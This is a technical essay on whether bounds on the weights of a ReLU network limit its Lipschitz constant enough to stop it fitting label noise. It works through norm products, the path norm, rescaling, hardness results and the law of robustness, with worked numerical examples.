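# Weight-norm bounds on a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant as a guard against fitting noise

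## The claim and the terms it needs

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple neural network that multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices and applies a nonlinear function between them. Here that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Engineers train the network on examples with known answers, called labels, some of which are usually wrong. A network with enough weights can memorize all the labels, including the wrong ones, and may then predict badly on new inputs.

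One old remedy for fitting noise is to keep the network's weights small. The rough argument is that a network with small weights computes a function that cannot change quickly between nearby inputs. It therefore cannot fit label errors, which jump about from example to example, but it can still fit the underlying pattern, which usually changes slowly.

In a simple example, 21 inputs are spaced evenly from −1 to 1, so neighbours lie 0.1 apart. The true relation is the curve x²/2, whose slope never exceeds 1 on this interval. Each label is the height of the curve plus or minus 0.5, with the sign chosen by a coin toss. One fitted function follows the curve and misses every label by 0.5. Another passes through every point. Wherever two neighbours have errors of opposite sign, this second function has to climb or fall by at least 0.9 over a distance of 0.1, which is a slope of at least 9. With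 201 inputs on the same interval, the slope rises to at least 99. Keeping the slope below 2 would therefore rule out the second function and keep the first, and the claim is that limiting the size of the weights does this.

### The terms

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define an MLP with D weight matrices, $W_1$ to $W_D$, and bias vectors, $b_1$ to $b_D$. The first layer computes ReLU($W_1x + b_1$), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. Each later hidden layer does the same to the output of the layer before it, using its own weights and biases, and the last layer has no ReLU. The width k is the number of units in the widest hidden layer, d is the number of input coordinates, n is the number of training examples, and no input is longer than B. In the picture, n = 21, d = 1 and B = 1. For example, |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) is an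 MLP with D = 2, k = 2 and no biases.

The Lipschitz constant of a function, Lip(f), is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of inputs:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{x \neq x'} \frac{|f(x) - f(x')|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

The Lipschitz constant of the absolute value is 1, since moving from 1 to 3 raises the output by 2 and no pair of inputs gives a larger ratio of output change to input change. Petersen and Zech use the constant to measure wild oscillation. They draw a polynomial of degree seven and a chain of straight segments through the same eight points. The polynomial swings much further between the points and has a far larger Lipschitz constant.

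The size of the weights can be measured in several ways. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The Frobenius norm is always at least as large as the spectral norm. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 4 has spectral norm 4 and Frobenius norm 5. The parameter norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the weights in the network, so four weights of size 1 give a parameter norm of 2. A norm product is the product of the layers' matrix norms, using the same norm for every layer. A norm budget is an upper limit on the parameter norm or on a norm product.

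These measures can disagree with the Lipschitz constant, and with each other, in networks of only two hidden units:

| Two-layer network on one input | Lip(f) | Product of spectral norms | Parameter norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x) + max(0, −x) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The same function, with $W_1$ ten times larger and $W_2$ ten times smaller | 1 | 2 | 14.1 |
| max(0, 10x) − max(0, 10x) | 0 | 20 | 14.2 |

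The rescaled network still computes the absolute value, but its parameter norm is seven times as large. The last network has large weights that cancel, so its output is always zero. Small weights force a small Lipschitz constant, but a network can satisfy a limit on Lip(f) while breaking a limit on the weights, so the two limits are different guards against fitting noise.

Label noise is the part of the labels that the inputs do not determine, here the coin-tossed 0.5. A function that follows the curve perfectly still has a mean squared error of 0.25, called the noise floor. Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly, including the noise, which brings the training error to 0.

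Capacity is the range of functions that a class of networks can represent. It includes both the ability to fit noise and the ability to fit the target function, and a weight-norm bound is meant to reduce the first without losing the second. Counting units does not achieve this. Petersen and Zech prove that a two-layer network with n − 1 hidden units can interpolate any n labels at distinct inputs if its weights are unrestricted, so 20 units are enough to fit the noise in the picture. Networks in use are much larger, and the forum post *The paper that killed deep learning theory* recounts that the same networks that generalise from true labels also memorise random ones.

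### The argument in three steps

The case for small weights as a guard against noise has this form:

1. A norm budget limits Lip(f).
2. A function with limited Lip(f) cannot fit the noise.
3. The target function still fits within the budget.

People often assert the conclusion without separating the steps, each of which can fail by itself and for its own reasons. Luo (2025) writes in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* that a lower Lipschitz constant makes the function smoother and helps the network generalise. The baseline expectation in the blog post *How does memorization affect l2?* is that a model's parameter norm grows with the amount it memorises.

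Step 1 is sound whenever the budget limits the spectral norm of every matrix, but the resulting limit on the Lipschitz constant can be too large to help. Spectral norms of 2 allow a Lipschitz constant of up to 4 in a network with two matrices and up to 1,024 in a network with ten. A limit of 1,024 would rule out nothing in the picture, even with 201 inputs. A budget can also limit the wrong quantity. Capping each individual weight does little to limit the spectral norm of a wide layer. A square matrix whose entries all equal 0.01 has spectral norm 1 at width 100 and 100 at width 10,000.

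Step 2 depends on how crowded the inputs are. Any function that interpolates the data must be at least as steep as the steepest line between two data points, and Petersen and Zech show that some function has exactly that slope. That slope is therefore the minimum needed to fit the noise. It is high on a crowded interval, but it can be low in many dimensions because the inputs can all lie far apart. For example, if one input lies at distance 1 along each of d axes, every pair is √2 ≈ 1.41 apart however large d is. Fitting random labels of +1 and −1 then requires a slope of only 2/√2 ≈ 1.41. If the target function is just as steep, no limit on Lip(f) can rule out fitting the noise without also ruling out the target.

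The network must also be large enough to compute such a gentle interpolating function. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses a conjecture of Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj about random labels on inputs spread evenly over a sphere. The conjecture is that a two-layer network of width k that fits n such labels has, with high probability, a Lipschitz constant of at least a fixed number times √(n/k). For 10,000 labels, this lower bound is 10 times the fixed number at width 100, but only the fixed number at width 10,000. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) establishes a similar trade-off for a much broader range of models and data. To fit d-dimensional data below the noise floor while keeping its Lipschitz constant bounded, a model needs on the order of nd parameters. A small network therefore needs a large Lipschitz constant to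 fit noise, while a very large one may not. A bound on the weight norm might still keep the large network from fitting noise, since even a function with a small Lipschitz constant can need thousands of separate bends, each with its own weights.

Step 3 fails if the budget is too tight for the target. The absolute value has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but no two-layer ReLU network computes it with a product of spectral norms below 2, so a budget of 1 on that product excludes a function that a limit of 1 on Lip(f) would allow. Huster and colleagues found in 2019 that ReLU networks under certain weight constraints cannot represent the absolute value, and *Approximation bounds for norm constrained neural networks* (2022) starts from this loss of expressive power. Petersen and Zech partly defend the step on the grounds that there is little hope of recovering a non-smooth target from limited data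 anyway. That defence works for jagged targets but not for the absolute value, which has only one corner and changes slope nowhere else.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument is older than the ReLU's popularity, and its early versions did not mention Lipschitz constants at all. In 1991 Krogh and Hertz, in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, set out to explain a technique that Hinton had already used in 1987. Weight decay adds a penalty to the training error, λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, so that every training step also shrinks each weight a little. For a linear network, which computes a single weighted sum of its inputs, they proved two effects. Where many weight vectors fit the data equally well, a very slight decay picks the shortest. Where the labels contain noise, a decay of the right strength keeps part of it out, and the best strength is

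$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\overline{u^2}}$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise and the denominator is the mean squared weight of the linear function behind the labels. With a noise variance of 0.2 and a mean squared weight of 1, the best λ is 0.2. Noisier labels call for more decay, and a target with larger weights calls for less, so the tension between keeping noise out and letting the target in was there from the start.

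In the linear case, the Lipschitz constant of a weighted sum is the length of its weight vector, so limiting the weights is the same as limiting Lip(f). The two limits differ in networks with hidden layers. For these networks, Krogh and Hertz had only a local argument, strictly valid for small label errors near a solution. They conceded that nobody can prove the smallest weights are the best choice in general, and appealed to Ockham's razor instead.

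Bartlett came to the matter from the question of how many examples a network needs. Earlier theory suggested that n should grow at least in proportion to the number of weights, yet networks often did well with far fewer examples. Bartlett (1998), in *The Sample Complexity of Pattern-Classification with Neural Networks*, considered two-layer classifiers in which the absolute weights entering each unit sum to at most A. Leaving logarithmic factors in A and n aside, the probability of misclassifying a new input is then at most an error estimate from the training set plus

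$$A^3 \sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}}$$

The width k does not appear in the bound, so adding hidden units does not change the guarantee as long as A stays the same. Bartlett took this as support for weight decay and for early stopping, which halts training before the weights grow large.

The result's dependence on depth and its use of sigmoid units limit what it can tell us about ReLU networks. The 1996 conference version, Bartlett's *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, covers networks with D layers, and its bound includes a constant multiple of A raised to the power D(D+1)/2. If that multiple equals 2, the factor is 8 for two layers and 32,768 for five. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) describes a strong dependence on depth, often exponential, as typical of bounds based on the size of the weights. Sigmoids are S-shaped functions with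 a nearly straight middle, and Bartlett explains that a sigmoid network with small weights stays in that part and behaves like a linear network. A ReLU has a corner at zero however small its inputs are, so small weights make a ReLU network flatter without making it linear.

The textbook argument links small weights to generalisation through the Lipschitz constant. Petersen and Zech associate large weights with large derivatives and oscillation. They treat wide networks with small weights as members of the class of Lipschitz functions, which gives them a generalisation theorem that does not depend on the number of weights. They assume that no weight exceeds some constant divided by k, so Lip(f) stays below a number that depends on the constant and the depth but not on the width. They find this assumption reasonable because standard initialisation draws random weights with a variance inversely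 proportional to the number of inputs to a layer, the weights of very wide networks hardly move during training, and many training routines penalise large weights.

The appeal to initialisation is weaker than it looks. A variance of 1/k means a typical weight of 1/√k, which is 0.01 at width 10,000. That is a hundred times the 0.0001 that the assumption allows for a constant of 1. A square matrix of such random weights still has a spectral norm of only about 2, because the contributions of its entries largely cancel. If training made those contributions add up instead, the spectral norm could reach 100 without changing the size of any entry or the Frobenius norm. Petersen and Zech themselves warn that the Lipschitz assumption may fail near the interpolation threshold, where a model has only just enough parameters to fit every label. In their example, the fitted function oscillates most strongly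 and has its largest weights at that threshold.

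## How a bound on the weights limits the Lipschitz constant

Step 1 is the claim that a bound on the weight norms limits Lip(f). We can prove this by tracking the distance between two inputs through the network, one layer at a time.

### From one layer to the whole network

For two inputs x and x′, the first layer computes $W_1x + b_1$ and $W_1x' + b_1$ before the ReLU. The bias cancels in the difference, which is $W_1(x - x')$. This difference is at most $\|W_1\|_2$ times as long as x − x′, by the definition of the spectral norm $\|W_1\|_2$.

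The ReLU cannot lengthen the difference between two vectors. It preserves the gap between two positive numbers, reduces the gap between two negative numbers to zero, and shrinks the gap between a positive and a negative number. For example, 3 and −2 are 5 apart, and the ReLU turns them into 3 and 0, which are 3 apart. Since the gap doesn't grow in any coordinate, the length of the whole difference vector doesn't grow either.

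After the first hidden layer, the two points are thus at most $\|W_1\|_2$ times as far apart as they were at the start. The second layer multiplies the distance by at most $\|W_2\|_2$, and so on to the output:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le \|W_1\|_2 \, \|W_2\|_2 \cdots \|W_D\|_2$$

The systematic review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives the bound the same way. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trace it to an early paper on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to mislead a network. The bound holds for any activation function whose own Lipschitz constant is at most 1, including tanh and the sigmoid.

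The slope of the network shows where the bound loses accuracy. Near a given input, each ReLU is either active and passes its input on, or inactive and outputs zero. The network is therefore linear there, and Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, write its slope as a product of masked weight matrices:

$$W_D \, M_{D-1} \, W_{D-1} \cdots M_1 \, W_1$$

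Each mask $M_i$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit of hidden layer i and a 0 for each inactive one. Lip(f) is the largest spectral norm of the product of weight matrices and masks over all the patterns of active units that real inputs produce. The norm product omits the masks and is computed as if every matrix stretched its input by its maximum factor.

The norm product equals Lip(f) only if the mask turns the output direction that one layer stretches most into the input direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux calculated how closely a mask can align these two directions when they are random. The best mask keeps only the coordinates in which the directions agree in sign, and in a wide layer the resulting alignment is 1/π, or about a third. If a single direction dominates every matrix, the norm product then overestimates Lip(f) by at least a factor of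 about π for each hidden layer, or about 100 in total for five matrices. This case is idealised because, in trained networks, the directions of neighbouring layers are not independent and a matrix can stretch several directions almost equally.

### From spectral norms to the parameter norm

Weight decay penalises the parameter norm, not the spectral norms, so the bound needs two more steps before it applies to weight decay. Write P for the parameter norm. The spectral norm of a matrix is at most its Frobenius norm, so the product of spectral norms is at most the product of Frobenius norms. The squares of the D Frobenius norms add up to P². By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the geometric mean of these squares is at most their ordinary average, P²/D. Raising both sides to the power D/2 completes the chain:

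$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le \prod_{i=1}^{D} \|W_i\|_2 \le \prod_{i=1}^{D} \|W_i\|_F \le \left(\frac{P^2}{D}\right)^{D/2}$$

The exponent makes the bound very sensitive to the parameter norm in deep networks. With ten matrices, the Lipschitz constant is at most 1 if the squared norm is 10, at most 32 if it is 20, and at most 1,024 if it is 40. With $D$ matrices, doubling every weight multiplies the bound by $2^D$.

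A network with three 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrices shows how much each step loosens the bound. If the weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2/1,000, a common initialisation for ReLU networks, each matrix has a spectral norm of about 2√2 ≈ 2.8 and a Frobenius norm of about √2,000 ≈ 45. The product of the spectral norms is about 23, and the product of the Frobenius norms is about 89,000. The last step doesn't loosen the bound further here because the three layers have the same Frobenius norm. P² is about 6,000, so $(6{,}000/3)^{3/2}$ is again about 89,000.

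The looseness comes entirely from replacing the spectral norm with the Frobenius norm. The spectral norm measures stretching only in the direction the matrix stretches most, while the Frobenius norm combines the stretching in all 1,000 directions. At width 4,000, with the variance reduced to 2/4,000, the spectral product would still be about 23, but the Frobenius product would be about 716,000. A limit on the parameter norm tight enough to guarantee a small Lipschitz constant would therefore exclude this network even at initialisation.

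Limiting the largest single weight gives an even weaker bound on the Lipschitz constant. Rahaman and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of a network with one output and hidden layers of width k by $w^D \sqrt{d}\, k^{D-1}$, where w is the size of the largest weight. In the random network, the largest of the three million weights is about 0.23. The same reasoning bounds each matrix's spectral norm by 230 and the network's Lipschitz constant by about 12 million.

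Even the bound of 23 is far above the typical stretch. About half the units in each hidden layer are inactive at a typical input, and the network stretches a small random change in that input by a factor of only about 1.4. Lip(f) is the largest such factor over all inputs and directions, so it lies somewhere between about 1.4 and 23.

### The path norm

Multiplying layer norms can combine large weights that never act on the same signal. The path norm avoids this. A path runs from one input coordinate through one unit in each hidden layer to an output. The path norm multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each path and adds up the results for all paths. In matrix form, with |W| for a matrix of absolute values and **1** for a vector of ones, it is

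$$\mathbf{1}^{\top} |W_D| \, |W_{D-1}| \cdots |W_1| \, \mathbf{1}$$

*Hidden Synergy* (Biswas, 2024) uses the path norm to bound a Lipschitz constant that measures the change in input by its largest absolute coordinate and the change in output by the sum of its absolute coordinates. In a network with one output, the path norm also bounds the ordinary Lip(f), because a vector's largest absolute coordinate is never greater than its length.

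The path norm also excludes biases. Biswas treats a bias as a weight on a connection from an extra unit whose output is always 1. That output doesn't depend on the input, so paths that start at the unit add nothing to the norm.

The function 0.1 · max(0, 10x) + 10 · max(0, −0.1x) equals |x|. One unit has an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1, and the other has an incoming weight of −0.1 and an outgoing weight of 10. The path norm is 10 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, but the product of spectral norms is about 100. This product multiplies the large incoming weight of one unit by the large outgoing weight of the other, although no path contains both.

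As Biswas notes, the path norm is never larger than the norm product that uses the same measures of distance. But it can be much larger than a bound from spectral norms, because it uses absolute values, so positive and negative weights can't cancel. In the random network with three matrices, the path norm is about 45 million, while the spectral product of 23, converted to the same measures of distance, gives a bound of about 23,000.

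### Why the bound runs one way only

The bound can be loose because large weights cancel, as in the earlier table, or because a unit never switches on. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second case with two weights. The first layer computes y = ReLU(1000x), and the second computes z = ReLU(−1000y). The product of the norms is a million, but the true Lipschitz constant is 0, because y is never negative, so −1000y is never positive and z is always 0.

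Biases can also determine how loose the bound is, even though they do not appear in it. In another construction by Kuang and colleagues, a single input feeds k units through weights of 1, and the units' outgoing weights alternate between −1 and 1. Both weight matrices have spectral norm √k, so the bound is k. If all the biases are equal, the units cancel in pairs and the output is constant. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, only half the units are active for inputs between −1 and 1. Their outgoing weights have the same sign, so the slope there has size k/2. With 1,000 units, the bound is 1,000 in both cases, but the Lipschitz constant is 0 in the first and 500 in the second.

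In deep networks, a small excess in each layer is enough to make the bound useless. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, consider a tent-shaped function on the interval from 0 to 1:

$$Z_1(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} - \mathrm{ReLU}\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - x\right)$$

The tent function $Z_1$ rises with slope 1 to a height of 1/2 and falls with slope −1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its two weight matrices each have two entries of absolute value 1 and spectral norm √2, so the product of their norms is 2. Feeding the output into a second copy changes nothing, because the output never exceeds 1/2 and the tent returns any input up to 1/2 unchanged. A chain of m copies therefore still computes $Z_1$, but its norm product is $2^m$, or 1,024 for ten copies.

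The excess arises because the spectral norm allows for both units of a copy contributing at once, but one is active only to the right of the peak and the other only to the left. Shi and colleagues count only units that can be active together, and their split norm product is exactly 1 for the whole chain. Most of the excess also comes from a wasteful choice of weights. Since the tent is never negative, a single unit with weight 1 can replace each copy after the first, which keeps the ordinary norm product at 2 at any depth.

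The last construction works in every ReLU network. Because ReLU(ct) = c · ReLU(t) for any positive number c, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the function unchanged. Rescaling a whole layer by the same factor, as with the rescaled absolute value in the first table, changes the individual norms but not their product. Rescaling units by different factors can change the product too, and Kuang and colleagues prove that rescaling can turn any ReLU network into an equivalent one with an arbitrarily large norm product.

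| Network | Lip(f) | Product of spectral norms | Bound from the parameter norm | Path norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x) + max(0, −x) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 · max(0, 10x) + 10 · max(0, −0.1x) | 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| ReLU(1000x), then ReLU(−1000y) | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Ten copies of $Z_1$ in a chain | 1 | 1,024 | 1,212 | 1,024 |

Rescaling does not change the path norm, because the factors c and 1/c cancel along every path, but the path norm is as loose as the others in the last two rows.

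### How much of the gap rescaling closes

Because rescaling leaves the function alone, the norm product of every rescaled version is a valid bound on the same Lipschitz constant, and so is the smallest of these products. Kuang and colleagues tried this on a small trained network. Its three matrices connect the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset to two hidden layers of 100 units and then to ten outputs. They trained it until it classified at least 97% of the test images correctly and bounded its Lipschitz constant in three ways:

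| Method | Upper bound on Lip(f) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 26.78 | not given |
| The same product after the best rescaling found | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| Semidefinite programming | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

Semidefinite programming is a form of optimisation over matrices. Rescaling achieved 54% of its reduction in about a ninth of the time. Kuang and colleagues report that the difference between the two methods nearly disappears in other settings, such as when an adaptive optimiser trains the network. All three figures are upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant, so its true value may be well below 17.88.

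A network with two units shows where the gap comes from. Let f(x) = ReLU(5x) − ReLU(3x), which is 2x for positive x and 0 otherwise, so its Lipschitz constant is 2. The incoming weights are 5 and 3 and the outgoing weights are 1 and −1, so the norm product is √34 × √2 ≈ 8.25. Rescaling each unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights have the same size lowers the product to 5 + 3 = 8. In a two-layer network with one input and one output, no other rescaling gives a smaller product, and this minimum equals the path norm.

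Rescaling removes the part of the bound that depends on how each unit's strength is divided between its incoming and outgoing weights. That part is small here because the weights are only mildly unbalanced, but it accounts for the drop from 100 to 2 in the second row of this section's first table. Weight decay also favours balanced units because it penalises the parameter norm. If the product of two weights is fixed, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal in size.

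A bound below 8 requires information about the ReLU. Semidefinite methods use the fact that the slope of each unit lies between 0 and 1. Under this constraint alone, the steepest case has the first unit fully active and the second inactive, which gives a bound of 5. The remaining gap between 5 and 2 comes from the biases. Both units switch on at x = 0, so the first is never active alone, but semidefinite methods ignore the biases and their bound must cover the worst choice of them. Kuang and colleagues prove that the resulting overestimate can grow in proportion to the width for a single hidden layer and exponentially with depth.

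The MNIST network is a mild case. In earlier measurements collected by Kuang and colleagues, the plain norm product is loose by a factor of 100 to more than $10^{20}$. They argue that much of this looseness is avoidable, since one can often lower the norm product of a network with more weights than it needs without changing its function much. Their constrained training method is based on this idea.

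### Why nobody limits the Lipschitz constant directly

Limiting Lip(f) itself would avoid all this looseness, but no known method computes it efficiently in general. Scaman and Virmaux proved that deciding whether Lip(f) is at most a given number is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so an algorithm that did this in time polynomial in the size of the network would prove P = NP. The obvious method is to try every pattern of active units, but the MNIST network has 200 hidden units and so up to $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$, patterns. The method also has to check which patterns real inputs produce.

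Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) report in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating the Lipschitz constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard for networks with three or more weight matrices. The task is also hard for deep networks with a single input. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees an approximation factor below 22/21 for ReLU networks with one input and one output. The task stays hard because a deep network can fold an interval many times. A tent function with slopes of 2 and −2 doubles the number of straight pieces each time it is applied, so a chain of 30 copies has more than a billion pieces.

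NP-hardness is a worst-case result, and computing the Lipschitz constant can be manageable for small networks. Scaman and Virmaux use a simple grid search as their reference for networks with no more than about five inputs. For larger networks, limiting the constant during training requires limiting something computable in its place, usually a bound based on the weights. Such a limit also excludes networks that have large weights but a small Lipschitz constant.

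### When a small Lipschitz constant allows small weights

The exclusion matters less if every gentle function also has a version with small weights. The question is then whether a small Lipschitz constant implies that small weights exist for the same function. Jentzen and Kröger (2022), in *On bounds for norms of reparameterized ReLU artificial neural network parameters*, answer it for networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and inputs from a fixed cube. They measure a function by its Lipschitz norm, which is Lip(f) plus the absolute value of the function at one chosen point. Writing L for this norm, they prove that every such network has an equivalent version whose weights and biases together have a norm of at most

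$$c\left(\sqrt{L} + L\right)$$

where c depends on the width, the number of inputs and the cube, but not on the function.

The square root comes from balancing each unit's incoming and outgoing weights. A hidden unit bends the function where it switches on, and the slope changes there by the length of the unit's incoming weight vector times its outgoing weight. The slope on either side of the bend is at most Lip(f), so the change is at most 2 Lip(f). Rescaling can therefore give the unit an incoming vector of length √Lip(f) and an outgoing weight of at most 2√Lip(f).

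This requires simplifying the network first. Units that bend the function in the same place have to be merged, which removes pairs that cancel. Units that never switch inside the cube are linear there and can share a single replacement. After this, the squared weights of a network with k hidden units sum to at most 5k Lip(f). The hidden units' biases also stay in proportion to √Lip(f), but the output bias may grow in proportion to Lip(f), which accounts for the second term.

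Jentzen and Kröger show that both terms are necessary. For example, the function 0.0001x needs an incoming and an outgoing weight whose product is 0.0001. The weights are smallest when each is 0.01, which is a hundred times the Lipschitz constant.

The weakness of the result is that its constant grows with the network's width. One of Jentzen and Kröger's corollaries covers data with one-dimensional inputs between 0 and 1 and labels between −1 and 1, where any two labels differ by no more than their inputs do. With five hidden units, some network that minimises the training error has no weight or bias above 56. With 1,000 units, the same formula gives a limit of about two million.

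Even at a fixed Lipschitz constant, the weight norm a function requires can grow with the network's width. A zigzag on an interval whose slope alternates between 1 and −1 has Lipschitz constant 1 however many bends it has. A two-layer network needs a separate unit for each bend, and because the slope changes by 2 there, the squares of that unit's two weights add up to at least 4. A zigzag with 1,000 bends therefore has a parameter norm of at least √4,000 ≈ 63 and, after the best rescaling, a norm product of at least 2,000. A limit on the weights can thus exclude a zigzag that any limit of 1 or more on Lip(f) would allow.

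*Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (2026) proves that deeper ReLU networks whose matrices all have spectral norms of at most 1 can approximate every function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, as closely as desired, on any bounded set of inputs. Such networks cannot compute the absolute value exactly, but they can approximate both it and the zigzag as closely as desired. If the bound instead applies to the norm that measures changes by their largest coordinate, there are functions with a Lipschitz constant of 1 that these networks cannot approximate arbitrarily closely.

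The theorem does not extend to the parameter norm. Closer approximations can require larger networks, and a matrix of width 10,000 with a spectral norm of 1 can have a Frobenius norm of 100. A bound on the spectral norms may therefore allow a function with gentle slopes and thousands of bends that a bound on the parameter norm rules out.

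## When fitting noise requires a large Lipschitz constant

Step 2 of the argument is that a function with a limited Lipschitz constant cannot fit noise. This step holds when the inputs lie close together or the network is small, but it fails for a wide network whose inputs lie far apart.

### Neighbours with opposite labels

If two inputs lie a distance r apart and have labels +1 and −1, a function that fits both must change by 2 over that distance, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 2/r. This bound is largest for the closest pair with opposite labels.

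Suppose 10,000 inputs are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and each is labelled +1 or −1 by a coin toss. Neighbours are about 1/10,000 apart and about half the neighbouring pairs have opposite labels, so a function that fits every label needs a slope of about 20,000. If the inputs are placed at random instead, the closest pair with opposite labels is about 0.00000002 apart, and the required slope is around 100 million. Almost any limit on Lip(f) would exclude such functions.

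If the 10,000 inputs are scattered at random over a sphere of radius 1 in 3,000 dimensions, most pairs lie about 1.41 apart. This is because the squared distance between two points on the sphere is 2 minus twice their inner product, and the inner product of two random points is typically about 1/√3,000 ≈ 0.018 in size. The largest inner product among the 50 million pairs is only about 0.10, so even the closest pair is about 1.34 apart. The two-point argument then gives a required slope of only about 1.5.

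More data would barely change this. A ball of radius 1 in 3,000 dimensions can hold at least $10^{3000}$ points that are all at least 0.1 apart, so no realistic dataset is large enough to force two points closer than that.

### A gentle function through every noisy label

The two-point argument gives a minimum slope, and an extension theorem that McShane and Whitney proved in the 1930s shows that some function attains it. Let L be the steepest slope between any two data points, and define

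$$f(x) = \min_i \left( y_i + L \, \|x - x_i\| \right)$$

Each term is an upward-opening cone with its tip at one data point, and f(x) is the height of the lowest cone at x. At a training input $x_j$, its own cone has height $y_j$. No other cone is lower there, because any other label differs from $y_j$ by at most L times the distance between their inputs. f therefore fits every label. Its Lipschitz constant is at most L because every cone has slope L.

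For example, if the inputs 0 and 1 have labels 1 and −1, then L = 2 and the cones are 1 + 2|x| and −1 + 2|x − 1|. Between the two inputs the second cone is lower, and f falls in a straight line from 1 to −1.

Petersen and Zech turn this construction into a ReLU network in their Theorem 9.6. They measure distance as the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, since a ReLU network can compute absolute values exactly. The smaller of a and b is a − ReLU(a − b), so the network can compare the cones in pairs, which takes 14 rounds for 10,000 cones. On the random sphere, the difference between two points is spread evenly over the coordinates, so the change of distance raises the ordinary Lipschitz constant only from about 1.5 to about 1.9. But the number of units grows in proportion to nd, and computing all the absolute differences here takes 60 million units.

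Another interpolating function shows how harmless fitted noise can be. It has a tent of radius 0.67 over each training input, with height +1 or −1 according to the label. The tents do not overlap, and their sides have a slope of about 1.5. A new random input lies about 1.41 from every training input, outside all the tents, so the function returns 0 there, which is the best possible prediction for a coin toss. If the labels were a target function plus noise, adding tents for the noise alone to the target would give a function that fits every label and still agrees with the target at almost every new input.

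### How many units a gentle fit needs

A small network may not be able to compute any of these functions. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) conjecture in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* that a two-layer network with k units needs a Lipschitz constant of order √(n/k) or more to fit coin-toss labels on the sphere. Such a network needs only about n/d units to fit the labels, so the smallest networks that fit them would have Lipschitz constants of order √d, which is about 55 in 3,000 dimensions. Keeping the constant from growing with the number of examples would take about one unit per example.

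That many units are also enough. Bubeck and colleagues gave each training input its own unit:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} 10 \, y_i \, \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i \cdot x - 0.9)$$

The $i$-th unit is active only on a small cap of the sphere around $x_i$. In high dimensions the caps are disjoint, so the function's Lipschitz constant on the sphere is at most 10 for any $n$.

With fewer units than examples, each unit has to fit several examples. Bubeck and colleagues grouped n/k inputs with the same label and found a direction that separates each group from the rest. This gives a Lipschitz constant of order n/k, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas the conjecture would allow √(n/k). With 100 inputs per unit, these are 100 and 10, ignoring constants.

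Part of the conjectured lower bound can be proved by comparing inputs only along the directions that affect the network's output. A network with k hidden units responds to changes in its input along at most k directions. If two inputs are 1.41 apart in 3,000 dimensions, they are only about 0.14 apart when measured along 30 typical directions. A network with 30 units that labels one input +1 and the other −1 therefore needs a slope of about 14. Choosing the directions after seeing the data reduces the required slope by at most a constant factor if n is at least d. This gives a lower bound of order √(d/k), which matches the conjecture when n is close to d but is uninformative once k exceeds d.

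Bubeck and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on random labels and recorded the steepest slope at 1,000 random inputs. Across many combinations of n, d and k, this slope grew roughly as √(n/k). With 10,000 examples and 10,000 units, it stayed about constant as d rose from 10 to 5,000. With 10n/d units, it grew in proportion to √d. These results support the conjecture only indirectly, because slopes at random inputs can be far below the Lipschitz constant. The tent function, for example, has slope 0 at almost every random input.

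### Counting the functions a network can compute

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke replaced the width with the number of parameters, p, and so covered deep networks and many other models. They proved that fitting the labels to a mean squared error of ε below the noise floor σ² requires, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma} \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

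A two-layer network has about kd parameters, so for such networks the bound becomes √(n/k), as in the conjecture.

The theorem has three main assumptions. The labels must contain some noise. The parameters may grow no faster than a power of n and d, and small changes in them must change the function by a controlled amount. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most of the input distribution. On the unit sphere, a function with Lipschitz constant L typically differs from its mean by no more than about L/√d. For L = 5 and d = 3,000, this is about 0.09.

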